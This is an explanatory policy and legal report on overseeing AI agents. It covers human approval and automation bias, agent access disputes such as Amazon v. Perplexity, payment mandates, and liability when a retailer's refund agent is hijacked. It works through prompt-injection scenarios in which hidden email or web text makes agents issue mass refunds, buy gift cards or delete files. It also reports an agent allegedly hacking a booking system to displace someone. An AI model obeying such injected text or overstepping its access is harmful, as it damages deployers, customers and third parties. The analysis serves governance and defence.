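If neither permissions nor instructions can cover everything, the usual fallback is to have a person approve each important action. Claude Code originally did this by default, asking its user before it ran a command. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless, and Anthropic also hired a research firm to run an experiment.

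The firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

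Adding the testers to the automated check would hardly have helped. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%), and the testers refused only six that it had allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions without enough scrutiny, and the EU AI Act's oversight duty for high-risk systems mentions it by name. The experiment is unusually direct evidence of it, but Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when announcing that it would make the automated check the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic's article doesn't give the share of safe commands that the check blocked. Without that figure, the 89% means little, because a check that blocked every command would have caught 100%.

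Outside the experiment, many users had already stopped reviewing. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. A deployer that relies on permissions therefore has to stop its own staff from loosening them, for example by letting only an administrator change them.

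An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives a more favourable account of experienced users. Newer users had all of Claude Code's actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It argues that a law requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

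Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since agents that stop less often are more useful. Its data support the conclusion fairly well for programming, where a person can run the code and undo most mistakes. Interrupting an agent works less well when the action takes only a second, as a refund can. Even for programming, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

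### Three ways to use a reviewer's time

The retailer can choose when to involve a clerk. At three minutes each, approving all 1,000 of the day's refunds would take 50 hours, or more than six clerks working eight-hour days. Each clerk would decide about 160 claims a day, whereas the testers were catching only one dangerous command in 20 after 50 requests. Requiring approval for every tool call would be worse, because the refund agent makes about four calls per claim. Clerks would then face 4,000 approvals a day, many of them for order lookups.

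If only 5% of requests need approval, the work falls to 2.5 hours. The retailer could require approval for the 50 largest claims, or pay every claim immediately and have a clerk check 50 at random afterwards.

| Arrangement | Review time a day | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every refund | 50 hours | Puts every claim in front of a person before payment | Clerks stop paying attention |
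| Approve the largest 5% | 2.5 hours | Stops expensive mistakes before payment | Fraudsters keep their claims small |
| Check a random 5% afterwards | 2.5 hours | Finds faults and frauds that recur | The money has already gone |

Random sampling can catch fraud that an approval threshold misses. If a fraudster files 50 false claims a day, averaging $60 and all below a $100 threshold, no clerk sees any of them before payment. A random sample of 50 from that day's 1,050 claims has a better than 90% chance of including at least one. The clerk may not recognise it as false, but someone reviewing claims together, without a customer waiting, can notice that several share a photograph or a delivery address.

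Checking every claim above a threshold and a random sample of smaller ones would take five hours a day, and each check makes up for the other's weaknesses. A hijacker could still do most of the damage before anyone looked at the sample, so protection against one would depend on the hard ceiling.

The information the clerk sees matters as well as the number of claims. A clerk who sees only "Refund $60?" can't judge the request. They also need to check the order, the photograph and the policy, so three minutes is a reasonable estimate. Kaptein and colleagues add that a reviewer who sees only the proposed action may miss a violation in an earlier step. In Claude Code, users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run single commands. Some of those rejections were surely matters of taste, but people seem to engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones.

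The retailer could also test its clerks by slipping known false claims into their work, much as airport security managers insert images of weapons into the scans that screeners watch. Two a day among the 50 would add six minutes of work and give 40 results over a month of 20 working days. A regulator could then ask what share of false claims the clerks catch, instead of only whether a human is involved.

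### From test results to working agents

Laboratory results can overstate or understate the risk to a working agent. Participants in the hijacking competition could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which tool call they had to trigger. A stranger emailing the retailer has neither advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. But real attackers can return and build on the agent's earlier replies, which the competition did not allow.

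An average success rate also gives every attack the same weight, however harmful. CAISI's five attacks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An agent that resisted the first but carried out the second would have the same average as one that did the opposite. Nor can a laboratory predict how many hostile emails the retailer will receive. If 0.1% of attacks succeed, 200 hostile emails a year would give about an 18% chance of a hijack that year, while 200 a day would make one almost certain within a month.

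Data from working agents avoid some of these problems, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a human involved in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and it tended to label them as having human involvement when there was none. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. The refund agent is quite different, because two of its four tool calls, the payment and the email to the customer, are hard or impossible to undo.

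Anthropic has also compared manual approval with its automated check in real programming sessions. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones. But the comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Users also chose which method to use, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

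## Whose permission an agent needs to enter a website or make a payment

A retailer can limit its own refund agent, but it doesn't choose the agents its customers send. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle asks a personal agent to log in to the retailer's website, claim the $60 and buy a replacement. The customer has given permission, but the retailer's terms of use forbid outside agents. Courts have only begun to consider whether the customer's permission is enough. Banks face a related problem when the agent pays, because they need to know what the customer agreed to buy.

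If a user's permission were enough, shoppers could pick any agent they liked, and a start-up could offer one without negotiating with every retailer. But retailers would have to work harder to tell honest agents from fraudulent ones. If an agent also needed the retailer's permission, the retailer could insist that agents identify themselves and keep passwords safe. It could also shut out agents that compare its prices with a competitor's. Neither rule would do much to stop a fraudster whose agent files 50 false claims a day, because that agent wouldn't ask for permission.

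### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The leading case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

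Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its shop about a year before suing. Perplexity agreed, but started again when it released Comet (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In its complaint, as summarised by PPC Land, Amazon says that it put a technical barrier around customers' accounts on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that Perplexity also declined to label the Assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them.

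Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under two laws. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes hacking a crime and lets victims sue. Under that law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation or beyond what Amazon had authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The second law, California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, also covers people who cause unauthorised access.

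Amazon objected that Comet did not disclose when it was shopping for someone and that it sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity replied that Congress had meant the law to prevent "breaking and entering" and that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon answered that an ordinary browser only displays pages, whereas Perplexity itself had said the Assistant behaved like an efficient human shopper.

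### What "authorisation" means

The federal act does not define authorisation, so both sides relied on earlier cases. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, using his own login. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that part of the system and his motive did not matter. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that collecting public profiles probably did not break the act, because viewing a page open to everyone requires no authorisation.

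An Amazon account is protected by a password, and Amazon allows the customer to log in. Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), about a company that entered Facebook accounts with logins users had volunteered. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke the company's access, and that the company's continued access after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), no court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before Amazon's case.

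### The rulings so far

On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order while the case continued) against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The order would have barred Comet's agent from password-protected areas and required Perplexity to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. It never took effect, because the judge suspended it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

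Outside groups with their own interest in who controls access to websites took sides in the appeal. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, supported Amazon. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation.

On 4 August a three-judge panel threw out the injunction. It concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, and it did not decide whether a customer's permission can override Amazon's ban. The panel called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", and held that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. It drew on a technical account in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from a digital rights group and its allies, which says that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

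The California claim failed for the same reason. This part of the ruling is less convincing, because the California law also covers causing a computer to be accessed, and the Assistant can't work without instructions from Perplexity's servers.

The Ninth Circuit panel was also worried about exposing ordinary users of agents to criminal liability (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

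The decision covers only the meaning of "access" and the evidence so far, and it leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that courts will now have to examine what an agent's maker does to help its users, because past some undefined point the maker, rather than the user, is the one acting. An agent that logs in from its maker's servers might be past that point.

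On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request for the full court to reconsider the case (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that server evidence contradicted. If that evidence shows Perplexity's servers contacting Amazon's directly, it would undermine a fact the panel relied on. No court has yet reached a final judgment.

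Amazon is taking a similar approach to Muse, Meta's personal agent, which it began blocking the evening before. Users saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had accepted. The Ninth Circuit had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. But customers are the ones who accept those terms, and a shop is unlikely to sue them over their purchases. It is more likely to close their accounts, or to claim that the agent's supplier induced them to break their contracts.

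### The same facts in Britain and the EU

British law might give a different answer. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to data, if they know the access is unauthorised. Perplexity's servers cause the user's computer to act, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that those servers accessed Amazon's. Consent must come from someone entitled to control that kind of access. For customer accounts on a shop's website, that is probably the shop, and Amazon's warnings would make it hard for Perplexity to claim it did not know the access was unauthorised.

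Perplexity could still argue that Amazon had given the customer access and that the customer was merely using a tool. The Act also creates only criminal offences, so Amazon would probably have to sue for breach of contract.

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access to a computer system without right when it involves getting past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its preamble says that breaking a website's terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. The software update that allegedly got around Amazon's barrier would therefore matter more than a breach of Amazon's terms. Contract law still gives website owners some control. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court held that a website's owner could restrict the use of its data by contract even if neither copyright nor the EU's special right in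 databases protected the data.

### How a service can recognise an honest agent

Fewer such disputes would arise if honest agents identified themselves and services could verify those identities. The simplest method is a declared identity, in which an agent puts its name in the user-agent string, the line of text that every browser sends to identify itself. A fraudster's agent can copy another agent's string, so this method is useful only for sorting agents that are already honest.

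Signed requests are harder to fake. With Web Bot Auth, the company operating an agent publishes a public key on its website, and a shop uses that key to check the signature on each request. The signature covers the shop's address and an expiry time, so a copied request fails the check if it is sent to another shop or after it expires. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, builds on this method and also lets a shop see whether an agent has come to browse or to pay.

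Delegated login applies OAuth to customers' agents. The customer signs in on the retailer's own page and approves a list of permissions, such as reading orders and filing a refund claim. The retailer can later cancel the agent's token without locking the customer out.

| Method | What the retailer learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Declared identity | What the agent calls itself | Whether this is true |
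| Signed request | Which operator's key signed the request, and that nobody altered the signed parts | Whether the customer agreed; whether the operator is honest |
| Delegated login | That someone with the customer's login approved these permissions | Whether the customer wants this purchase; whether a claim is true |

A hijacked agent would still pass all three checks, and so would the agent of a fraudster with a real account, but the retailer would at least know which company to contact.

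### Security or a way to exclude rivals

Agents that identify themselves are also easier to block, which may be why Perplexity declined to label its requests. Amazon has commercial reasons to block agents. It has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and is testing an agent that buys from other retailers inside Amazon's app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. SiliconANGLE suggests that tens of billions of dollars in advertising could be at stake, since agents don't look at ads. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was trying to stifle competition and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

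Amazon's security concerns are reasonable too. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use what people put in its secure storage without seeing their passwords or payment methods. A supplier that held millions of logins would be an attractive target for attackers, and a retailer that couldn't turn away an insecure agent would have to deal with the resulting fraud. Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

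Amazon could have both motives, so a regulator would do better to look at the conditions it sets. Security is a believable explanation if a shop admits any agent that signs its requests, uses delegated login and has a working contact for fraud reports, but much less believable if the shop refuses agents that do all this while admitting its own.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, and the British rules based on it, a bank must let an authorised company read an online payment account or start payments from it when the customer consents. The company must identify itself to the bank. The bank may refuse only for objectively justified reasons relating to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and must report the refusal to its regulator. Senator Warner's bill would create a comparable arrangement for large American platforms. Such an arrangement requires a licensing system and a regulator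 with enough staff to judge refusals, which may be excessive for agents that make ordinary household purchases.

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give users, and third parties they authorise, continuous access to the data users generate there. An agent might therefore be able to read a customer's order history, but the Act would not clearly entitle it to place an order.

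### How a payment mandate records what the customer approved

Once a retailer lets an agent in, someone still has to show that the customer agreed to pay. With an ordinary card payment, the bank sees an amount and a merchant, but it doesn't see what the customer told the agent. A payment mandate is a signed record meant to fill this gap. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as first published in September 2025, the replacement kettle could go through these steps:

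1. The customer asks the agent for a similar kettle costing at most $60, delivered by Friday.
2. The agent writes down its understanding of the request, along with the payment methods it may use and an expiry time. The customer signs this "intent mandate" with a key on their own device, which they might unlock with a fingerprint.
3. The agent finds a kettle, and the retailer signs a cart that states the exact item, price and delivery terms.
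4. If the customer is present, they check the cart and sign it, which creates a "cart mandate". If they are not, the agent buys under the intent mandate. The retailer can insist that the customer confirm first if the request is unclear.
5. A separate "payment mandate" tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

If the cart came to $600, anyone comparing the two signed records could see that it exceeded the limit. A hijacker could not forge the customer's signature without the key. They could still steer the agent to a dishonest shop that charges $59 for a worthless kettle, and the intent mandate would then limit the customer's loss but not prevent it.

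The record's accuracy also depends on how carefully the customer reads it before signing. If the agent wrote "a camping kettle" by mistake and the customer signed without noticing, the mandate would make the agent's mistake look like the customer's choice. Anthropic's experiment with coding approvals suggests that people will often sign without noticing such errors.

Mastercard's Agent Pay gives the agent a token that stands in for the card number. The token is tied to that agent and to the customer's consent. The bank can see that an agent made the payment, and a stolen token would be much less useful to a thief than a card number.

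### When the customer didn't intend the purchase

Payment law may treat two $600 charges that an agent makes on a customer's card very differently. In the first case, hidden text on a web page hijacks the agent, and it sends gift cards to a stranger. In the second, the agent misreads the customer's request and orders them ten $60 kettles.

Under American rules, who bears the loss depends on whether someone other than the customer made the payment without authority, and whether the customer benefited. For debit cards and bank transfers, the official commentary on the federal Regulation E says that a customer who gives someone, such as a relative, the means to pay bears the whole loss if that person spends more than they should, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A bank could apply the same reasoning to the ten kettles. Calling the agent a tool, as the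 Ninth Circuit did under a different law, would not help the customer, because the customer would then have made the payment personally.

A purchase hijacked through prompt injection is harder to classify. The American consumer finance regulator treats a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing a login and uses it to take money, but a transfer generally counts as authorised if the fraudster persuades the customer to send it. In a hijacked purchase, the fraudster never holds the login and the customer never decides to pay. The customer has the better argument, since the fraudster had no authority and took all the benefit, but a bank could reply that the payment came from the customer's chosen agent.

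Under British and EU rules, a customer must consent to a payment in the way agreed with the bank. If the customer disputes a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to show consent. If the customer had signed a mandate for at most $60, a $600 payment would arguably fall outside it, whether someone had hijacked the agent or the agent had misread something. A customer who had only given the agent a card number and told it to shop would have a weaker case.

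| Card used | Hijacked agent buys gift cards for a stranger | Agent misreads the request and buys ten kettles |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | Customer owes at most $50 if the payment counts as unauthorised | Probably authorised; customer depends on the shop's returns policy |
| US debit card | Usually at most $50 or $500 if unauthorised, depending on how soon the customer reports it | Customer probably bears the cost unless the shop takes the kettles back |
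| UK card | At most £35, and generally nothing for an online purchase | Refund if outside the customer's consent; otherwise 14 days to cancel the order |
| EU card | At most €50, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent | Much the same as in the UK |

Another British and EU rule may help with the kettles. When a payment goes through the retailer, as card payments do, a customer who did not approve an exact amount can have the payment refunded if it was larger than they could reasonably have expected. They normally have eight weeks to ask.

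The same laws are also meant to prevent unintended purchases. A customer paying online must usually confirm the payment in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, and the confirmation is valid for only one amount and one payee. A customer who saw "$600" on the screen could refuse. But this requirement conflicts with an intent mandate, which leaves the price and often the shop open so that the agent can buy while the customer is asleep. The EU exempts some payments of up to €30, but the replacement kettle costs more than that. Regulators would have to decide whether a signed spending limit is an adequate substitute for confirming each payment.

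Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most scam victims who send money by bank transfer through the Faster Payments system, up to £85,000. The rule covers consumers who are deceived into paying, but it is unclear whether it applies when the fraudster deceived only the consumer's agent.

When a bank refunds a card payment, it can often recover the money from the retailer, which may already have sent the goods. Retailers therefore have a reason to prefer agents that present a signed mandate, provided the card networks accept the mandate as evidence in a dispute.

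## Who answers for harm when several parties share an agent

When a shopper's agent is hijacked, payment rules often make a bank refund the shopper, and the bank may then recover the money from the retailer. No such rule protects a retailer whose own agent is hijacked. The retailer bears the loss unless it can show that another party should pay, and several parties had some control over what happened. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) lists liability among five contested issues because no settled framework divides responsibility among the companies involved.

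### Following one loss

Suppose an attacker opens a customer account and emails the retailer about a cracked kettle. The attacker hides instructions in the email for the refund agent to refund thousands of old orders to a list of prepaid cards. The retailer has set no daily limit on refunds, and it lets the agent send them to cards other than the one used for the purchase. At one $60 refund a second, the agent pays out $500,000 in about two hours and 19 minutes.

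The attacker plainly owes the money. The hidden text is strong evidence of dishonest intent, so the retailer mainly has to prove who sent the email. The retailer probably won't find the sender or the money.

Here the attacker is also the user. If the attacker had sent the email from an honest customer's account, the retailer would realistically need proof that the customer took part to have a claim against them. A customer's personal agent might pick up the hidden text from a web page and pass it on. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, responsibility in such cases probably depends on what authority the customer gave the agent and what the set-up led others to believe. A customer who told an agent to claim $60 did not authorise a request for $500,000.

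The retailer, as deployer, could be a defendant as well as a victim. If the agent had also leaked customers' records, those customers could argue that a careful retailer would have restricted the agent. The lack of a daily limit would support their argument and reduce what the retailer could recover from others.

The retailer would start its claim against the agent's supplier with their contract. It would have to show that the supplier broke a promise, such as a promise to check each refund against an open complaint, and that keeping it would have prevented the loss. Software contracts often cap damages at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a retailer that pays $40,000 a year could recover at most 8% of its loss.

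The model developer is harder to hold liable because it sold the model to the supplier and may have no contract with the retailer. The retailer could claim that the developer was negligent in training the model. But under the American economic loss rule, courts generally don't let a business recover purely financial losses from a party it has no contract with, whether it sues for negligence or for a defective product. English courts are similarly reluctant. The developer could also argue that the attacker's crime caused the loss, although that defence is weaker when the crime was foreseeable, as prompt injection now is.

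### Which logs would prove it

| Claim against | Fact in dispute | Records that could settle it | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who sent the email and collected the money | Email routing data, account sign-up details, card records | Email provider, retailer, card issuer |
| User | Whether a real customer took part | Login history, instructions to the customer's own agent | Retailer, supplier of the customer's agent |
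| Deployer | What the agent was allowed to do, and who was watching | Permission settings with dates, alarm history | Retailer |
| Agent supplier | Which checks ran before each refund | Tool calls, software version, result of each check | Agent supplier |
| Model developer | Whether a better model would have ignored the hidden text | The exact text the model received, model version, safety tests | Agent supplier, model developer |

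The retailer therefore has much better evidence of its own carelessness than of anyone else's. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, notes that people harmed by AI may struggle even to recognise that a system was responsible. American courts can order a defendant to hand over documents before trial. For ordinary cases, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, therefore overstates the difficulty when it calls proof of negligence an "impossible burden" if the evidence is locked inside a few laboratories. But fees for lawyers and technical experts could easily use up much of a $500,000 claim.

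American courts generally admit records that a business keeps routinely, and a qualified person can certify in writing that a computer system produced a log accurately. The other side can still challenge a log that someone could have altered. Courts can penalise a company that fails to keep relevant records once it should expect a lawsuit. The retailer should write to its supplier immediately to ask it to keep its logs, since software may overwrite them after a few weeks.

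Srinivasan (2026) wants a log entry whenever one agent passes work to another, and identity standards that connect each agent to its developer. Otherwise, investigators could have a complete record of what an agent did and still not know which company to sue.

Whether a better model would have prevented the loss can be shown only as a probability, because a model may follow the instructions in an email on one run and not on the next. Experts who had the exact text of the email could replay the attack. Suppose the retailer's model follows the instructions in 30 runs out of 100, and a hardened version that the developer could have released follows them in three. If the hardened version fails only where the ordinary one would also have failed, it would have prevented 27 of every 30 successful attacks. The chance that it would have prevented this one is therefore 90%, above the usual civil standard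 of more likely than not.

If the hardened version obeyed in 15 runs, the chance would be exactly 50%, and the retailer would fail to prove causation. A developer could therefore omit a precaution that would have halved the risk, and no single victim could prove that the omission caused their loss. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but courts have rarely extended that idea beyond medicine.

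### The competing rules

| Rule | Who would pay | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer responsibility | The retailer, for its own loss and those of outsiders | That the retailer put the agent to work |
| Negligence | Each careless party | Carelessness, causation, and a duty that covers this kind of loss |
| Product liability | The maker of defective software | A defect and causation, usually with injury or property damage |
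| Strict developer liability | The model developer, however careful it was | That the model caused a kind of harm the rule covers |
| Agency law | The retailer, for harm to outsiders | That the agent committed a legal wrong while doing its job |

The simplest rule is to hold the deployer responsible, and the CMA largely does this by treating a retailer's agent like an employee. Customers then have an obvious company to claim from. But the rule does not help the retailer recover its own $500,000, even if the model was unusually easy to hijack.

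Supporters of negligence think courts can adapt it without much help from legislators. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI mostly fits traditional tort law, the law on compensation for wrongs. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises Herbosch as arguing that only complex systems and systems that benefit third parties create distinctive problems, which call for targeted changes. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, take a compatible view in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, endorsing a Stanford white paper's argument that autonomy alone should not create a gap in responsibility. Courts would still have to decide how careful each company should have been, and they have few precedents.

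Product liability focuses on what a company sold rather than what it did. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which an American court let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer. That case followed a teenager's death, and product liability covers deaths far more readily than a retailer's lost money.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability by comparing frontier AI development with blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law makes people who do such things pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, because the activities are uncommon and care does not remove the risk. The comparison is more persuasive for a model that can break into computer systems than for one that answers customer complaints. The strict liability bill that the Future of Life Institute drafted for legislators applies only to catastrophic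 harm, so the retailer could not use it.

When a court finds several companies at fault, how the loss is divided can matter more than the finding of fault. Suppose a retailer loses $500,000, and a court assigns 50% of the blame to the missing attacker, 20% to the retailer, and 15% each to the supplier and the developer. If each company pays only its own share, the retailer recovers $150,000. Under joint and several liability, the retailer could collect $400,000, everything beyond its own share, from either the supplier or the developer, which could then try to recover from the others. This rule protects the victim when a party at fault can't be found, but it might make a developer that was 15% to blame pay 80% of the loss.

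The product liability model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would allow joint and several liability. For cases where several developers' agents work together, Srinivasan suggests three options: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The presumption would give victims a defendant without a long argument over each developer's share of the fault. It would also encourage the coordinating agent's developer to keep good logs, since it could rebut the presumption only by proving that somebody else was at fault.

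### Where the comparison with an employee breaks down

Under agency law, an employer usually has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, and many people would apply the same rule to software. But as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, the rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort, and software has no legal duties to breach. Courts can ask whether a human clerk would have committed a tort by doing the same thing, but the institute warns that this comparison may obscure important differences. It would prefer the law to give AI agents their own duties, with a human or company still paying.

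The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which courts often follow, avoids the problem by treating a program as the tool of whoever uses it, so the user is responsible for the consequences even if the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected. This rule is straightforward to apply when a customer sues the retailer over the refund agent, but it doesn't help decide how the retailer and the companies that made the agent should divide the cost. Deborah DeMott, the Duke law professor who was the restatement's chief drafter, returns to the subject in a forthcoming article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*.

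Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that companies could use AI to escape laws that depend on intent, because software has no intentions. They would hold AI to objective standards, by asking what a reasonable person would have done or by treating foreseeable results as intended, and make the people and companies behind it responsible.

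Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports a case in Australia in which a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The user may not have intended any hacking, and the agent can't have had a guilty mind in law. Under an objective standard, a court would consider only whether breaking into the system was an acceptable way to get a place. The standard would not settle whether the user, the agent's supplier or the model developer should compensate the person who lost their place.

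In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt compares AI agents with human ones. Both know things that the person delegating the work doesn't, have discretion, and may not be loyal. Employers respond with incentives, monitoring and the threat of punishment, but Kolt argues that these may not work on software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions nobody can interpret. He therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure that makes agents visible and supports liability.

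The refund agent illustrates his point. A clerk told by email to refund 8,300 old orders to prepaid cards would probably ask a manager, partly out of fear of losing their job. The agent has no job to lose and no savings to compensate its employer with. It can also finish issuing the refunds before anyone notices. A trick that fools one clerk may fail on the next, but the same email might work at every retailer using the same model. Ordinary employment also has no equivalent of the model's developer, which shapes the agent's judgement and sells it to many retailers.

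### The law in Europe and California

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including software that runs on a supplier's servers. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. The supplier of a defective agent couldn't reduce its liability by pointing to the attacker's actions. A model developer can also be liable if its model is a defective component of the agent.

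The retailer would benefit from these rules but cannot use them to recover its $500,000, because only individuals can claim and the directive does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, except for property used only for work and data used professionally. A customer whose personal agent followed a planted instruction and deleted family photographs could claim the cost of restoring them.

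A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped more. Proposed by the European Commission in 2022, it covered fault-based claims, including those brought by companies, and in some cases would have let a court presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, which leaves such claims to national law. French law is much more open than German law to claims for purely financial loss, so whether the retailer wins might depend on which of the two applies.

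Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a new right to compensation. According to Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website on AI and robot law, defendants can still argue that they took ordinary care, that the harm was unforeseeable, that the AI didn't cause it or that the claimant was partly at fault. The refund agent's supplier could not argue that the model decided by itself, but it could argue that the attacker caused the loss and that the retailer should have set a limit.

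### The American federal drafts

The Trump administration says it would rather rely on liability than on new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But The Fulcrum reports that a federal policy framework took nearly the opposite position on misuse, that developers shouldn't be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Hijacking a refund agent is this kind of misuse. Few precedents establish who pays, partly because developers and deployers both shape a model's behaviour, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

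Members of Congress released two narrower proposals in early October 2026. Josh Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act in the Senate after a hearing on the issue. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new rules at the hearing put him at odds with much of his party. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which generally requires proof of intent.

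*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a bill from US senators that would set separate liability tests for an agent's operator and its developer. The operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. The developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Both could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits. The bill would fit the Hugging Face break-in well but the refund case badly, because the agent in the refund case used the retailer's own key to spend the retailer's money and didn't hack anyone.

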